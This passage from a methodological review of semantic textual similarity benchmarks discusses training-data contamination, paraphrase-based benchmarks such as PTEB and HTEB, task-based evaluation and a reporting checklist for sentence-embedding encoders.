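Chen and Jacucci suggest another design for new collections, in which each target has two instructions, one that uses the label's words and one that doesn't. The STS equivalent is to write two paraphrases of each sentence, one that keeps most of its words and one that replaces them.

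### Contamination

Contamination can bias the comparison with lexical baselines in an encoder's favor. Test pairs that leak into training can raise the encoder's score but not that of a word-count baseline, which has no training data.

Test pairs can easily leak into STS training data. The STS Benchmark's training pairs come from the same shared tasks as the yearly STS test sets, so a model trained on the benchmark may be tested on some of the pairs it was trained on. To measure this overlap, Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2024), in *Space Decomposition for Sentence Embedding*, computed the Jaccard coefficient between the four-word sequences in the training pairs and those in each test set. They also took SimCSE, which was originally trained on entailment data without STS ratings, and trained it further on the STS Benchmark. The table shows its Spearman correlations before and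 after.

| Test set | Four-word overlap with the training pairs | SimCSE | After training on STS Benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2014 | 0.149 | 80.2 | 89.3 | 9.1 |
| STS 2012 | 0.117 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 3.9 |
| STS 2015 | 0.068 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 5.1 |
| STS Benchmark test | 0.026 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 2.8 |
| SICK | 0.024 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| STS 2013 | 0.015 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 4.8 |
| STS 2016 | 0.007 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 2.7 |
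| BIOSSES (biomedical sentences) | 0.0001 | 68.4 | 76.6 | 8.2 |

The largest gain is on the set with the most overlap, and SICK, which comes from outside the competitions, shows no gain. But BIOSSES, which has practically no overlap, gained almost as much as STS 2014, so leaked text can't explain all of the improvement. Training on human ratings also teaches a model how people use the scale.

Ponwitayarat and colleagues also compared a version of Sentence-BERT trained on the STS Benchmark with the original SimCSE. On the seven standard STS sets, Sentence-BERT scored 80.7 and SimCSE 81.6. On three sets with little or no overlap with the training data, Sentence-BERT fell to 62.3 and SimCSE to 69.7. They took this as a sign that leakage had given Sentence-BERT a shortcut. However, two of the three sets are parts of a Polish collection, which naturally shares no word sequences with English training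 data, and this makes the comparison less clean. On BIOSSES, the only English set of the three, SimCSE led by 4.5 points.

The Jaccard coefficient can also understate a leak. If a test set is a tenth the size of the training set and lies entirely inside it, the coefficient is only 0.1. A better measure is the share of test sentences that have an exact or near copy in the training data. Researchers can then report the score with and without those sentences.

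The check takes little computing but requires access to the training data, which many developers don't publish. It also misses leaked test items that have been paraphrased. Frank and Afli cite a 2023 study in which rephrased test items passed the standard contamination checks, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

### Rewording the test

Frank and Afli's PTEB, the Paraphrasing Text Embedding Benchmark, changes the wording of the test instead of inspecting the training data. A language model rewrites the sentences each time someone runs the evaluation, so a model can't have memorised them. Because the model rewrites the two sentences of a pair separately, they may also lose words they had in common. The method has three steps:

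1. **Choose a judge.** Ask several language models to rate STS pairs and keep the one that agrees best with the gold scores. This was Gemma 3 27B, with a mean Spearman correlation of 83.2.
2. **Choose a paraphraser.** Have each candidate rewrite the sentences, then compare how much of the meaning survives according to the judge, how much the wording changes and how long it takes. Gemma 3 27B won again. Its paraphrases scored 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the original, and it changed the wording the most.
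3. **Test the encoders.** Paraphrase every test sentence, keep the old gold scores, compute the usual correlation, and repeat with six random seeds.

The table gives mean Spearman correlations over nine English STS datasets.

| Encoder | Original wording | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | −5.0 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84.4 | 79.3 | −5.1 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 81.5 | 78.8 | −2.7 |
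| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 69.3 | 67.6 | −1.7 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Scores fell 10.5 points on STS 2012 but rose 0.5 on STS 2022, whose texts average 461 words. Some rankings also changed, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B leading on the original STS 2012 pairs but falling behind mxbai and E5-Mistral on the paraphrased ones. Smaller models were not more fragile, since the Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points.

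Frank and Afli suggest that high scores on the original wording may come partly from lexical shortcuts. Alternatively, paraphrasing may have changed how similar the sentences are, so that the old gold scores no longer fit. They tested this second possibility in a follow-up, *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), in which people rated 50 STS Benchmark pairs before and after paraphrasing. The two ratings differed by 0.65 points on average, and by no more than one point for 88 percent of pairs.

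If those differences were all real changes in meaning, normally distributed, on a test with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 5, they would lower a perfect system's correlation by about 13 percent, more than the 5 to 6 percent the encoders lost on the STS Benchmark. Much of the 0.65 difference must be ordinary disagreement between raters, because the same people's ratings of the unchanged pairs differed from the gold scores by 0.79. The study is too small to separate that disagreement from real changes in meaning, so the encoders' losses are an upper limit on how much they rely on particular words.

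PTEB does not include a lexical baseline, and adding one would help. If paraphrasing removes shared words as intended, the word-overlap baseline's score should drop far more than the encoders' scores.

HTEB extends the method to eight kinds of rewriting, including summarizing, lengthening and translating, and tests 16 encoders on 32 datasets. English scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 without the translations. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth. Leaving out datasets that a model was known to have trained on slightly increased the average English drop, to 8.8 points, so known contamination does not explain the drop.

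Paraphrasing STS data takes little compute. Gemma takes 0.27 seconds per text, so one run over the STS Benchmark's test set takes about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The main risk is that the result depends on the paraphraser. In an early check, the scores of four of five encoders dropped most with Gemma, which changed the wording most. Paraphrases written by a language model may also be unusually easy for encoders trained on text from language models.

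### A task beside the correlation

An evaluation should report a system's correlation with similarity ratings alongside a measure from the task the system will perform, such as finding passages or scoring translations, because one can rise while the other falls. When Ponwitayarat and colleagues further trained the DiffAug encoder on the STS Benchmark, its mean score over the seven standard STS sets rose from 82.4 to 84.2, but its score for re-ranking search results fell from 47.4 to 46.7.

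Abe and colleagues examined vocabulary as well as sentence length, and found that the STS data lack many words found in the applications. Before relying on an STS score, researchers can compare the sentence lengths in their own texts with those in the STS data, and compute the share of words in their texts that also occur in the STS data. Wang and colleagues add that the STS datasets began as a competition between similarity systems and were not meant as a general test of sentence embeddings.

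Evaluating on the task itself requires labelled examples, and the task may have its own lexical solution. In Chen and Jacucci's Android data, BM25 ranked the right element first more often than any encoder did. An evaluation therefore needs to run the lexical baselines on the task as well as on the STS pairs.

### Checklist

- Report raw overlap, frequency-weighted overlap and SIF, with settings chosen on development data.
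- Give the correlations between model, overlap and ratings, and the partial correlation they imply.
- Show scores in overlap bands, with the number of pairs in each.
- Describe how the pairs were found, and release all ratings, including the rejected ones.
- State what share of the test sentences occurs in the training data, or that nobody can check.
- Repeat the test on paraphrases with several seeds, and run the lexical baselines on them too.
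- Add a result from the intended task and, where wording must not decide the answer, a diagnostic set.

### The objection from real use

A test without any lexical cues would be unlike most of the text people use these systems on. Sentences about the same thing tend to share words, as in Abdalla and colleagues' relatedness data, so an encoder that ignored shared words would do worse on ordinary text. A benchmark made only of reversals and paraphrases without shared words could rank one search system above another that users would prefer.

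Adversarial pairs should supplement ordinary pairs rather than replace them, and a single average over both is not enough. The main score can come from pairs in which shared words are as informative as they are in practice, with separate scores for pairs in which shared words are absent or misleading. How much weight the separate scores deserve depends on how much harm an error could do. A slightly worse list of related articles matters little, but treating "administer the drug" and "withhold the drug" as equivalent could cause serious harm. Frank and Afli similarly advise anyone who uses their benchmark only for English to leave out the translation tests or report them separately.
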